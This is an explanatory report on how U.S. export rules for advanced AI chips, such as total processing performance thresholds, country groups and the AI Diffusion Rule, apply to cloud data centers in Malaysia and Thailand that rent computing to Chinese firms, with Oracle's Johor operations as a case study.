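# Cloud Data Centers in Malaysia and Thailand and the Reach of U.S. Chip Export Rules

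## Chips, export law and the parties to a cloud contract

Operators of cloud data centers in Malaysia and Thailand rent out advanced American-designed AI chips over the internet. Some customers are Chinese companies that U.S. export rules prevent from buying the same chips. Those rules developed around the shipment of goods, and it is not obvious how they apply when the chips stay in place and the owner sells only computing power.

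In a simplified example, NVIDIA, a chip designer in California, sells an H100, a processor for training and running AI models. A server maker in Taiwan mounts it with seven others in one machine. An American cloud company buys the machine and installs it in a rented hall in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. A company in Shenzhen then opens an account with the cloud company, and its engineers train a model on the machine from China, though the chip never enters the country. Using a chip over a network without possessing it is called remote access.

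### Exports, reexports and licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military applications. *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is the shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

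In the Johor arrangement, the shipment of the server from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport. If the server maker had assembled it in Texas, the delivery would be an export. A stopover in Singapore would not change the destination, because BIS treats an item in transit as going to the country where it ends up. If the cloud company later sells the server to another firm in Malaysia, that sale is an in-country transfer. The login from Shenzhen is harder to classify. Nothing ships and the server keeps its owner, so the login could count as a transfer only if it changed the chip's end use or end user, and it is disputed whether a tenant can be an end user at all.

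An item can be subject to the EAR and still not need an export license. A license is required only where another part of the regulations says so, e.g. for a type of item going to a certain country, or for a certain use. An exporter therefore starts with the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalog of controlled items, in which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. As BIS wrote the entry in 2023, one qualifying chip is enough to bring a computer, such as a server, under 4A090. Entries ending in ".z" cover equipment that BIS lists elsewhere for other reasons but that reaches the same performance. Together these are the advanced computing items. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS calls them "SI" items, for Super Intelligence, following an executive order that replaced the term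 "artificial intelligence".

When a license is required and no exception applies, someone must apply for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 772*, the EAR's glossary, defines the applicant as a person with authority to determine and control the export or reexport. For advanced computing items, the applicant must attach a purchase order or equivalent contract, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity stated in that document.

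Exports that require a license can still go ahead if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants one. How restrictive the requirement is depends on the review policy BIS attaches to it, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. BIS can therefore make a requirement stricter or looser without changing who must apply. The agency's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license but had a better chance of getting one.

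### Foreign-made chips

Most advanced chips of American design are made in Asia, but U.S. export law can still apply to them in two main ways. First, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value for most destinations, or more than 10 percent for a few under the heaviest embargoes. The second, more important for AI chips, is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how a chip was made. It covers a foreign-made chip that meets the performance parameters for advanced computing items if the chip is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. The rule applies to those chips wherever in the world they are sent. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the H100, and if it does so with tools that derive from listed American technology,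 the chip is subject to the EAR when it leaves the factory and remains so after it reaches Johor. BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), even while it formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier worldwide licensing scheme.

### Country Group D:5

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups and sets license requirements by group. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a U.S. arms embargo. It includes China, which for export control purposes includes Hong Kong. It does not include Macau, so the chip rules name Macau separately in the recurring phrase "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5." *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*, from the law firm Fenwick, lists Afghanistan, Iraq, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela among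 the other embargoed countries. Malaysia and Thailand are not in the group.

Membership in D:5 follows foreign policy and can change quickly. The White House announced the end of the arms embargo on Cambodia, Thailand's neighbor, on October 26, 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed the country from the D:5 list in February 2026. Such a change affects more than shipments to the country, because BIS also uses D:5 to classify companies by whether they or their ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, are headquartered in a listed country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur can therefore fall under a D:5 rule even though Malaysia is not in the group.

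### Why the government restricts computing power

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the first chip controls of October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it aimed to stop exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. BIS reasoned that advanced chips are used to train AI models, which can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It added that China seeks the chips as part of a goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

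The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, keeps this reasoning and adds cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, algorithmic theft and disinformation to the dangers. It is concerned with computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". The argument rests on the judgment that a model trained with so much computing power could serve military or intelligence purposes, so it does not require proof that the company in Shenzhen works for the army.

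If that judgment is right, the chip's location matters much less than a rule based on shipping implies. A model trained in Johor is a file, and its developer can copy it to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew the same conclusion in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which described the aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Renting a chip still differs from owning one in a way that matters for security, because an operator can close a tenant's account but nobody can recall a chip from Shenzhen.

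The rules have a second, competing aim, which is to preserve American technological leadership. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, treats that leadership as part of national security, and BIS wrote in 2023 that it had tried not to undercut it or interfere unduly with trade. The 2026 press release also commits the United States to promoting its technology abroad. Blocking every foreign rental of an American chip would defeat this aim, so the agency needs a way to distinguish the rentals that worry it from the rest.

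### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

To control computing power, BIS needs a number for it. The EAR use total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines for a single chip as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and it is the basic step of the matrix arithmetic in AI models. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers by convention count the multiplication and the addition separately. Twice MacTOPS therefore normally equals the figure on a data sheet, in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or teraFLOPS (the same for floating-point numbers), and in practice TPP is that figure times the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. Chips run faster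 on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length offsets this, so a maker cannot escape the control merely by quoting a slower rate at higher precision.

If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest TPP is the one that applies. The rate used to calculate TPP must be the one for "dense" matrices. NVIDIA's chips have a feature called sparsity, which doubles the rate when enough of the numbers in a matrix are zeros that the chip can skip, and data sheets often quote the doubled figure.

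NVIDIA lists 3,958 teraFLOPS at 8 bits for the SXM version of the H100, which is used in large AI servers. According to a footnote on the data sheet, this figure includes sparsity, and the rate without it is half as high, at 1,979 teraFLOPS. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 15,832.

| Number format | Listed peak (teraFLOPS) | Dense peak | Bit length | Dense peak × bit length |
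|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| FP16 | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| FP64 (Tensor Core) | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

The 8-bit and 16-bit rows agree because the chip runs exactly half as fast on numbers twice as long. Under the 2023 text, a TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to put a data-center chip in the top control category, 3A090.a. The choice of the highest value matters because the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold, but would be below it if only 64-bit performance counted. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more can also qualify if it packs enough performance into each square millimeter of silicon. TPP also varies between versions of the same product. The H100 on a PCIe card, which fits a standard server slot, comes to about 12,100 by the same method.

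Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of many chips. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656, and a thousand such chips come to about 15.8 million. License applicants already have to report this total for the items they want to ship. It measures peak speed and does not reflect how long a customer uses the chips or how busy they are. A tenant that rents a thousand H100s for one afternoon has access to the same aggregate TPP as one that rents them for a year, although the second can do far more computing.

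### Who is who in a cloud arrangement

Several companies usually separate the chip maker from the cloud user, so regulators have to decide which of them an export rule applies to.

| Party | What it does | In the Johor arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs and sells the chip, often using an outside foundry | NVIDIA, with TSMC as foundry |
| Server maker | Builds chips into complete machines | A manufacturer in Taiwan |
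| Owner of the servers | Holds title to the machines | The American cloud company |
| Landlord | Provides the building, with power and cooling | A Malaysian property company |
| Operator | Runs the servers and sells computing on them | The American cloud company |
| Reseller | Buys computing from an operator and sells it on | None here, but one could stand between operator and tenant |
| Tenant | Rents computing without owning the chips | The company in Shenzhen |
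| Tenant's own customers | Use the products that the tenant runs on rented chips | People who use the company's chatbot |

In what follows, "tenant" means a customer for computing, and "operator" means the cloud company that rents the hall. The operator is also a tenant of the building in the ordinary sense, but the word is not used that way here.

Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. They run data centers in many countries and sell access to AI chips, storage, databases and ordinary computing to many customers. They own some of their sites, where one company is landlord, owner and operator, and rent halls at others, as in Johor. Smaller GPU clouds (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip to which the H100 belongs) sell little besides access to AI chips. Such a company may lease most of a site to a single large tenant,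 and its headquarters may be in the United States, the host country or elsewhere. Some landlords rent out only space and power. Their customers bring their own machines, and the landlord does not need a login to them.

The company that owns the servers may also be different from the one that operates them. A finance company may buy the servers and lease them to the operator, or a data center may own the equipment and lease it to its customers. *Charting a Path to US Export Controls Compliance*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, addresses the second case and advises the parties to specify in the lease who decides on the equipment and who must supply the information that exporters need for a license. It adds that the controls may apply throughout a chip's life, including its use, storage and disposal, so who is responsible still matters after delivery. BIS's November 2026 rule requires the data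 center's owner or operator, or any "other party making the transfer", to seek a license for certain later changes in use.

A small change in these roles can alter the legal position even when the work stays the same. Suppose the Shenzhen company sets up a Malaysian subsidiary, which buys the eight-chip server and places it in the same hall. The engineers log in from the same desks and train the same model. But the Chinese group now owns the chips, and somebody has to ship them to it, so an ordinary export rule can apply to that shipment. When the group rents the server instead, the only shipment goes to an American company.

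### Four possible triggers

BIS could base a license requirement on any of four facts about the Johor arrangement, and its November 2026 rule uses all four. The first is the server's location, Malaysia. The second is where the company that receives the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered. The third is who uses the chips, in this case the engineers in Shenzhen and their employer. The fourth is the amount of computing, which triggers the requirement once the operator supplies more than a set aggregate TPP to the customers the rule covers.

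## Why cloud companies build in Malaysia and Thailand

Malaysia had 117 data centers with a combined maximum electricity demand of about 23,500 megawatts, investment minister Johari Ghani told reporters on November 4, 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). In the first nine months of the year, the country approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in 86 projects, which was 35.2 percent of approved investment across all sectors.

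Neither figure measures computing power in operation. Companies may spread approved investment over many years or drop it. The industry measures data centers in megawatts because electricity limits how many chips they can run. The minister's total of 23,500 MW across 117 sites averages about 200 MW per site, while *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom* (Chandler, 2025) gives the capacity of a medium-size data center as 40 to 50 MW. The total therefore probably includes power that operators have reserved for later. The consultancy Arizton counts a pipeline of only 6,000 MW for all of Southeast Asia, about four times what the region runs today, in a forecast cited in *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026).

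Growth has still been very fast. The market researcher DC Byte put Johor's capacity at 10 MW in 2021 and more than 1,500 MW in 2024, although the later figure must include unfinished sites if Arizton's count is right. Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

### Singapore's shortage of land and power

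Singapore is Southeast Asia's digital hub, and many of the region's undersea cables come ashore there. It is also a small island that imports water and power. By 2019 its data centers used 7 percent of its electricity, and the government stopped approving new ones. As Chandler describes, developers crossed the strait to Johor, where land was cheap and electricity plentiful.

This pause can explain only part of the boom. Johor had only 10 MW of data center capacity in 2021, two years into the pause, and Singapore lifted the pause in January 2022, before most of the growth. Data centers take time to plan and build, so some of the capacity that opened in the next two years was probably already planned or under construction. But the largest wave of investment came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Data center investment in Malaysia exceeded $10 billion in 2023 and tripled in 2024, according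 to the property consultancy Knight Frank.

Singapore's underlying shortage continued after the pause, and demand still spills over into Johor. When the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud opened two data centers there in 2026, Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026) linked the move to spillover demand from Singapore. The shortage explains well why Johor, rather than another part of Malaysia, had sites and developers ready when demand for AI computing arrived, but it does little to explain the size of that demand.

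Johor's nearness to Singapore's cables matters mainly for services that must respond quickly, such as online games, stock trading and video, where delay between the user and the data center (latency) costs the provider money. One large technology park in Johor lies 40 miles (about 64 kilometers) inland from the border crossing. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the distance adds less than a millisecond to a straight-line round trip, and a service for users in Singapore can run in Johor with almost no added delay.

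Network delay matters much less for training an AI model. The chips work through a fixed set of data for days or weeks, so a delay of tens of milliseconds between Johor and an engineer in Shenzhen hardly affects the work. The developer can choose a site for its land and power, even thousands of miles away. This helped Malaysia win business from far outside the region, but it also makes that business easier to lose. If an export rule covered only chips in Malaysia, a tenant that trains models could move its next cluster to another country with spare electricity, while a video service for Singapore would have fewer alternatives.

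### Electricity, water and permits

Speed was probably more important than price. In 2023, Malaysia's main electricity utility, Tenaga Nasional, started the Green Lane Pathway, a program that aims to cut the wait for a data center's grid connection from more than three years to 12 months. Some developers in Johor build at a similar pace. DayOne, a Singapore-based landlord with several sites there, has built data centers and brought them to full operation in under a year, according to *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

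A fast connection to the power grid is worth a lot to a company that rents out AI chips. Customers of the smaller GPU clouds often sign contracts for two or three years and rarely for more than five, and newer chips appear during that time. An operator that waits three years for electricity can miss the demand for a whole generation of chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) observed in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that shortages of electrical equipment, transmission lines and power plants were slowing construction in the United States. Malaysia could offer large amounts of power when the United States, the largest market, was short of it.

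Cheap land and electricity also attracted builders, but the savings are smaller than they look. Malaysia's government expects data centers to pay a premium for water and power, which companies seem willing to do, and the hot climate raises cooling costs. A company looking mainly for low running costs would often do better in a colder country.

Tax breaks probably had a smaller effect, since many countries offer incentives similar to those from Malaysia's federal government. A special economic zone that Johor and Singapore agreed to in January 2025 adds more, but Johor's boom was well under way by then. Politics may also have helped. *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*, a newsletter article on Johor's growth, notes that Malaysia has good relations with both the United States and China, which lowers the risk for companies from either.

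Water and power are becoming constraints. In 2025 the mayor of Johor Bahru, the state's largest city, told investors that Johor did not have enough of either. Late that year the state banned two categories of data center that can each need up to 50 million liters of water a day, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). New projects in Johor must also show where their electricity will come from. Chris Howard of the consultancy JLL said people support data centers in general but object to having one nearby. Johor has had the country's first protests over a data center complex.

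### Customers in Malaysia and data residency

Some customers need a data center inside their own country. A bank or public agency may have to keep certain data within national borders, a requirement called data residency. Many other companies want a fast local connection. Oracle (2024) gave both reasons when it announced its Malaysian plans. It also advertised services that would help customers keep AI models within the country.

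These needs can justify a cloud region, the group of data centers a customer selects to run its software, but they cannot explain a boom as large as Johor's. The research firm IDC expected Malaysia's public cloud market to grow by 27.2 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, or 3.3-fold over five years, while Johor's data center capacity grew about 150-fold in three years. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures sales and the second measures megawatts, and because Johor started from almost nothing. But Patel and colleagues, who tracked individual sites, counted about 3,000 MW under construction in Malaysia in January 2025, as much as Meta had used worldwide a year earlier to serve all its traffic. They concluded that only AI could use so much capacity in one place.

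### Demand from Chinese companies

U.S. rules have prevented Chinese companies from importing the most advanced chips since 2022. The companies could still lawfully rent these chips abroad, and several of the largest did. Beijing has also added restrictions, so looser U.S. rules would not necessarily bring this demand back to China.

ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, is the most important of these customers. It rents space in Johor directly from landlords. Data Center Dynamics' *TikTok owner ByteDance to expand Malaysia data center footprint* identifies it as the anchor tenant of the developer Bridge Data Centres' site in Sedenak Tech Park, and reports that it plans to invest a further RM1.5 billion. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that it is also by far DayOne's largest customer. ByteDance rents chips from cloud companies as well. The Decoder, an AI news site, cites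 a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance plans to use about 36,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through Aolani Cloud.

DayOne began as the international arm of GDS Holdings, a Shanghai data center company, according to the trade publication Capacity. GDS started the business in Singapore in 2022, and the arm separated from GDS and took the name DayOne in January 2025. DayOne later reported customer commitments of about 1,000 MW across all its markets. In October 2026, a group of seven banks doubled the financing for its Johor expansion to RM30 billion, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*.

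An anonymous Shanghai-based source who had managed a data center project in Malaysia told Mustaffa that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients. This is one person's account of future capacity, but it fits what analysts believe about DayOne's customers. A Chinese share of about half is plausible for AI computing in Johor, but it is probably too high for all data centers in Malaysia, since many serve ordinary cloud customers.

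Export controls created only part of this demand. ByteDance and Alibaba have many users outside China, and they would want some servers in Southeast Asia even if they could buy any chip at home. The controls gave them a reason to train models there as well. This is the cause most exposed to a change in American law.

OpenAI has also signed a multi-year agreement with Firmus, an Australian developer, for dedicated capacity at two Malaysian sites (Wang, 2026, *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*). Some of the sites could therefore find new tenants if Chinese companies left. Official investment figures don't show how many, because they record the investor's country rather than the tenant's. In the first nine months of 2026, the United States was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia across all sectors, with about RM60 billion, ahead of China and Singapore with around RM38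 billion each. An American company's servers count as American investment even when a Chinese company rents them, and a Chinese group can invest through Singapore.

### What the American companies promised and built

The four large American cloud companies announced their main Malaysian plans within months of one another. Lim (2024), in *Malaysia bags another cloud deal from U.S. Big Tech*, reports that Amazon pledged $6.2 billion, slightly less than Oracle, and that Google pledged $2 billion.

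| Company | Announced for Malaysia | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | More than $6.5 billion | Opened a cloud region in Kulai, Johor, in February 2026 |
| Amazon | $6.2 billion | Opened a cloud region in August 2024 |
| Microsoft | $2.2 billion | Bought land in Johor for $95 million |
| Google | $2 billion | Began construction near Kuala Lumpur in October 2024 |

The pledges cover different periods. Amazon's runs through 2037, according to the trade site GovCon Exec, so its yearly spending could be modest. The companies are still expanding. In September, Lee (2026) reported in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* that Microsoft and Google were leading the next round of growth in Malaysia's AI capacity.

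The four pledges total about $17 billion, roughly a sixth of the investment Malaysia has attracted since 2021. Much of the rest comes from landlords such as DayOne, which construct buildings and rent them to cloud companies or directly to ByteDance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI data centers using satellite images and company disclosures, puts the capital cost of DayOne's campus at Nusajaya in Johor at $17.9 billion in *DayOne Nusajaya*, more than the four pledges combined. It estimates that the chips there had the computing power of 34,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and of 584,000 in October 2026. The later figure corresponds to an aggregate TPP of about 9.2 billion. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

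### Thailand

Thailand is farther from Singapore than Malaysia is, so it has gained less from the overflow. But it has its own cloud customers and land for large campuses. In May 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of a "significant commitment" to new cloud and AI facilities in the country, without giving an amount. Google said that September that it would invest $1 billion in a data center and other cloud infrastructure in Thailand. DayOne also says it plans to expand there.

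Malaysia's tighter conditions may send more business to Thailand. Nicholas Tuan, an analyst at the property firm Savills, told Reuters in July 2026 that he was already seeing more inquiries about Thailand, where developers were building larger campuses in the south. He added that Johor remained among the most stable locations for infrastructure, government support and resources. Thailand's appeal seems to depend partly on limits elsewhere, much as Johor's did at first.

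Oracle's documented route into Thailand is a partnership. In August 2024 Advanced Info Service, a Thai telecommunications company, announced a cloud service that would use Oracle Alloy, according to Baseline's *Oracle investing $6.5 billion in Malaysia*. Alloy is a version of Oracle's cloud that partners adapt and resell to their own customers. The Thai company would sell the computing and know the customers, while Oracle supplied the technology. Under a rule based on where a company has its headquarters, it could matter whether Oracle or its partner counts as the operator. A national cloud service also differs from Oracle's business in Johor, where by most accounts it rents tens of thousands of AI chips to one tenant.

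### Oracle's operations in Johor

On October 2, 2024, Oracle announced that it would invest more than $6.5 billion to open a public cloud region in Malaysia, which it presented as a service for organizations in the country. It did not disclose the region's location. The announcement mentioned clusters of up to 131,072 Blackwell chips, but this was the largest size that a customer could order from Oracle's cloud in general, not the number of chips in Malaysia.

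Oracle opened its Malaysia West 2 (Kulai) cloud region on February 2, 2026, according to its *New Region in Kulai, Malaysia* (2026). The region has one "availability domain", Oracle's term for a separate group of one or more data centers within a region. Oracle was still adding services two months later, when it announced a file storage product there in *Malaysia West 2 (Kulai) region availability* (2026). Kulai is a district of Johor. Sedenak Tech Park is in the district, as Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* notes, and Oracle is one of several cloud companies with a presence in the state. These details don't identify the building that houses the region or the building's landlord.

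A cloud company can run a region entirely from leased data centers. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Oracle could not build its own data centers in mid-2025, so it leased them from developers. One of its main landlords in Asia was DayOne, and they ranked Oracle as DayOne's second-largest customer, after ByteDance. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan (Correct)* (2025) supports the relationship, at least for a neighboring site. In July 2025, it cited unnamed people who said that Oracle would lease DayOne data centers on the Indonesian island of Batam, near Singapore, as the sole tenant of plots that could support at least 120 MW. Oracle had opened a public region on the island two months earlier, according to its *New Region in Batam, Indonesia* (2025).

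Leasing suited Oracle, which entered the cloud business years after Amazon, Microsoft and Google and competed for large AI contracts by being faster and cheaper. Its rivals could have matched its prices but generally preferred business with higher returns. Oracle also accepted a mismatch that many companies would avoid. Landlords wanted leases of ten years or more, while customers for AI chips usually committed to five at most. If a customer left early, Oracle would still owe the rent and own the servers.

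Oracle's link to ByteDance rests mainly on analysts' estimates. In June 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believed that ByteDance was Oracle's largest GPU customer, and they credited the partnership with making Johor the second-largest AI hub in the world. They also wrote that people in the industry widely believed most of Oracle's GPU capacity in Southeast Asia went to ByteDance, but they gave no contract or customer list to confirm this. The cluster they believed was the largest the two companies shared was due to reach 600 to 700 MW within a year and perhaps 2,000 MW by 2028.

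The AI Diffusion Rule, since mostly repealed, would have let approved American cloud companies place no more than 7 percent of their controlled computing power in any one country, such as Malaysia. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues calculated that Microsoft's plans would bring it close to this limit and that Oracle was far above it. This supports the earlier evidence but does not independently confirm it, because the data came from the same firm. It suggests that Oracle's concentration in Malaysia was unusual among the large American cloud companies, and ordinary local demand would not explain it.

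Oracle remained a supplier to ByteDance with several Malaysian data centers in November 2026, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Just Walked Away From a $7 Billion Tencent AI Deal*. That month Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Faces China Chip Rule*, quoted the Bloomberg reporter Mackenzie Hawkins, who called Chinese customers a significant portion of Oracle's business. Chinese customers matter less to Oracle's future contracts, because OpenAI reportedly accounts for about half of the $664 billion customers have committed to pay the company.

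Oracle's public region and its business with ByteDance appear to be partly separate. The Kulai region opened seven months after analysts described a large partnership between the two companies in Johor. If the analysts were right, ByteDance was already using chips there under a direct contract, outside any public region. A customer this large may take whole halls for itself, which would make it easy for the operator to identify.

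In this account, DayOne or another developer is the landlord, Oracle owns and operates the servers, and ByteDance is the tenant, much as in the simplified Johor example. But ByteDance also rents halls directly from DayOne, and the machines in those halls could belong to ByteDance, Oracle or another cloud company. A DayOne site's capacity in megawatts is not enough to determine which arrangement applies.

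Oracle's largest reported lease to a Chinese company in the region never went ahead. Around October 1, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Tencent would rent about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle for five years at an estimated cost of $7 billion, or $14,000 per chip per year (about $1.60 an hour). Tencent was to pay about 30 percent in advance.

On November 4 the newspaper reported that Oracle had canceled the contract after U.S. officials raised concerns, although American rules still allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had separately urged Tencent to support Chinese chips (Stan, *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the cancellation, and neither company answered its questions (Business Standard, *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal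 under Trump's pressure*, 2026). The contract covered several Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia, but the host countries are not public, so it is unclear whether any of the 100,000 chips would have been in Malaysia or Thailand.

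## Rules keyed to the place of installation, and the exemption for American companies

A destination-based license requirement depends on an item's classification and the country it is going to. If the regulations list that combination, the shipment needs a license whoever the buyer is. For a server, the destination is in practice the place where it will be installed. An end-use control applies only when the exporter has "knowledge" that someone will use the item in a certain way. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of such use, so the exporter has to ask questions about the customer.

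Location is the easiest of the four possible triggers to check, because the order contains a delivery address that a customs officer can compare with the shipping papers. But chips at the same address in Johor can serve a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI developer. And once the cloud company has installed a server, a destination rule doesn't apply again until the company ships the machine to another country or, if the rule covers in-country transfers, sells it to another firm in Malaysia.

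### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The first chip controls, in October 2022, required a license for shipments to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Macau in January 2023. Partly out of concern that chips would reach China through other countries, BIS then extended the requirement from China and Macau to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for a few members that it also lists as close partners. The revised rule took effect on November 17, 2023.

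BIS had drawn up these groups for other purposes. D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, many of them current or former communist states, and D:4 lists countries of concern for missile technology. In 2023, D:1 included Vietnam, and D:4 included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia and Thailand were in none of the three groups.

In 2024, a server maker in Taiwan therefore needed a license to send a machine with eight H100s to Ho Chi Minh City, but not to send the same machine to Johor or Bangkok. The main exception was for buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country, since shipments to them required a license almost anywhere. This exception did not affect American cloud companies. Malaysia avoided the license requirement because it was absent from lists that BIS had made with missiles and older rivalries in mind, not because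 BIS had judged AI data centers there to be safe. Johor's data center industry happened to grow fastest during this period.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule closed the gap by requiring a license for the most advanced chips worldwide, and relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three tiers of countries.

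The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these countries could receive chips there without a license. The bottom tier, Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, remained almost closed to chip exports. The middle tier included Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, counts more than 120 countries in it.

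Each middle-tier country had a national limit. From 2025 through 2027, ordinary buyers in Malaysia could together have imported chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 49,900 H100s. The limit would have allowed fewer of the newer chips, such as about 21,900 of NVIDIA's Blackwell B200s, which each have a TPP of about 36,000.

Larger projects needed validated end-user status. BIS reviews a recipient once, including its security and ownership, and exporters can then ship to it without applying for a license each time. BIS created the status in 2007 for trusted civilian buyers in China and extended it to data centers in October 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule divided the data center version in two. A company from almost any country outside the bottom tier could seek "national" status, which covered a single host country and came with a fixed ceiling. Only companies from top-tier countries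 could seek "universal" status, which let them build in most of the world with one approval, provided they stayed within limits set as fixed shares of their own computing power.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Who could use it | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for small orders | Individual buyers | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| National limit | All ordinary buyers in the country together | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | 49,900 |
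| National validated end user | One company in one country | Rising to 5.06 billion TPP by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | One company from a top-tier country | 7 percent of its own total in any one country | Depends on the company |

Epoch AI puts the aggregate TPP of DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor at about 9.2 billion in October 2026. That is nearly 12 times the national limit and more than a single national validated end user could have installed in all of Malaysia. Under these limits, a campus of that size could have gone ahead only if several approved companies had shared it, or if one approved company had very large computing capacity in other countries.

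#### A worked example of the per-country share

A company with universal status had to satisfy a separate ratio for each middle-tier country:

aggregate TPP installed in the country ÷ the company's aggregate TPP worldwide ≤ 0.07

Such a company could place no more than 25 percent of its total in all countries outside the top tier combined. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

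Suppose an American cloud company owns one million H100s, with an aggregate TPP of 15.8 billion. It may install up to 70,000 of them, or about 1.1 billion TPP, in Malaysia. It may install up to 250,000 in all middle-tier countries combined, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it needs at least four countries to use the full allowance. It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

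Now suppose the company already has 100,000 chips in Johor, or 10 percent of its total. It could remove some of them, or it could add chips in other countries until the Johor chips were only 7 percent of the total. The second option would require about 429,000 more chips, for a worldwide total of about 1,429,000. In general, the company needs a little over 13 chips in other countries for each chip in Malaysia to keep Malaysia's share at 7 percent.

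The ratio therefore favored companies that were already large at home. A cloud company with only 100,000 chips worldwide could have put 7,000 in Malaysia, one-tenth as many as the company in the example, even if both had the same customers and security. This helps explain why Patel and colleagues found Oracle, unlike Microsoft, far above the limit in Malaysia. Oracle had a smaller business overall and had put an unusually large share of it in Johor.

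### Oracle's objections

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, attacked the rule in posts on the company's website in January 2025. He said it would bring ordinary commercial cloud computing under export licensing for the first time and would apply to existing installations. He also estimated that it would shrink the world market for American chip and cloud companies by 80 percent, and argued that it would leave the lost business to Chinese competitors.

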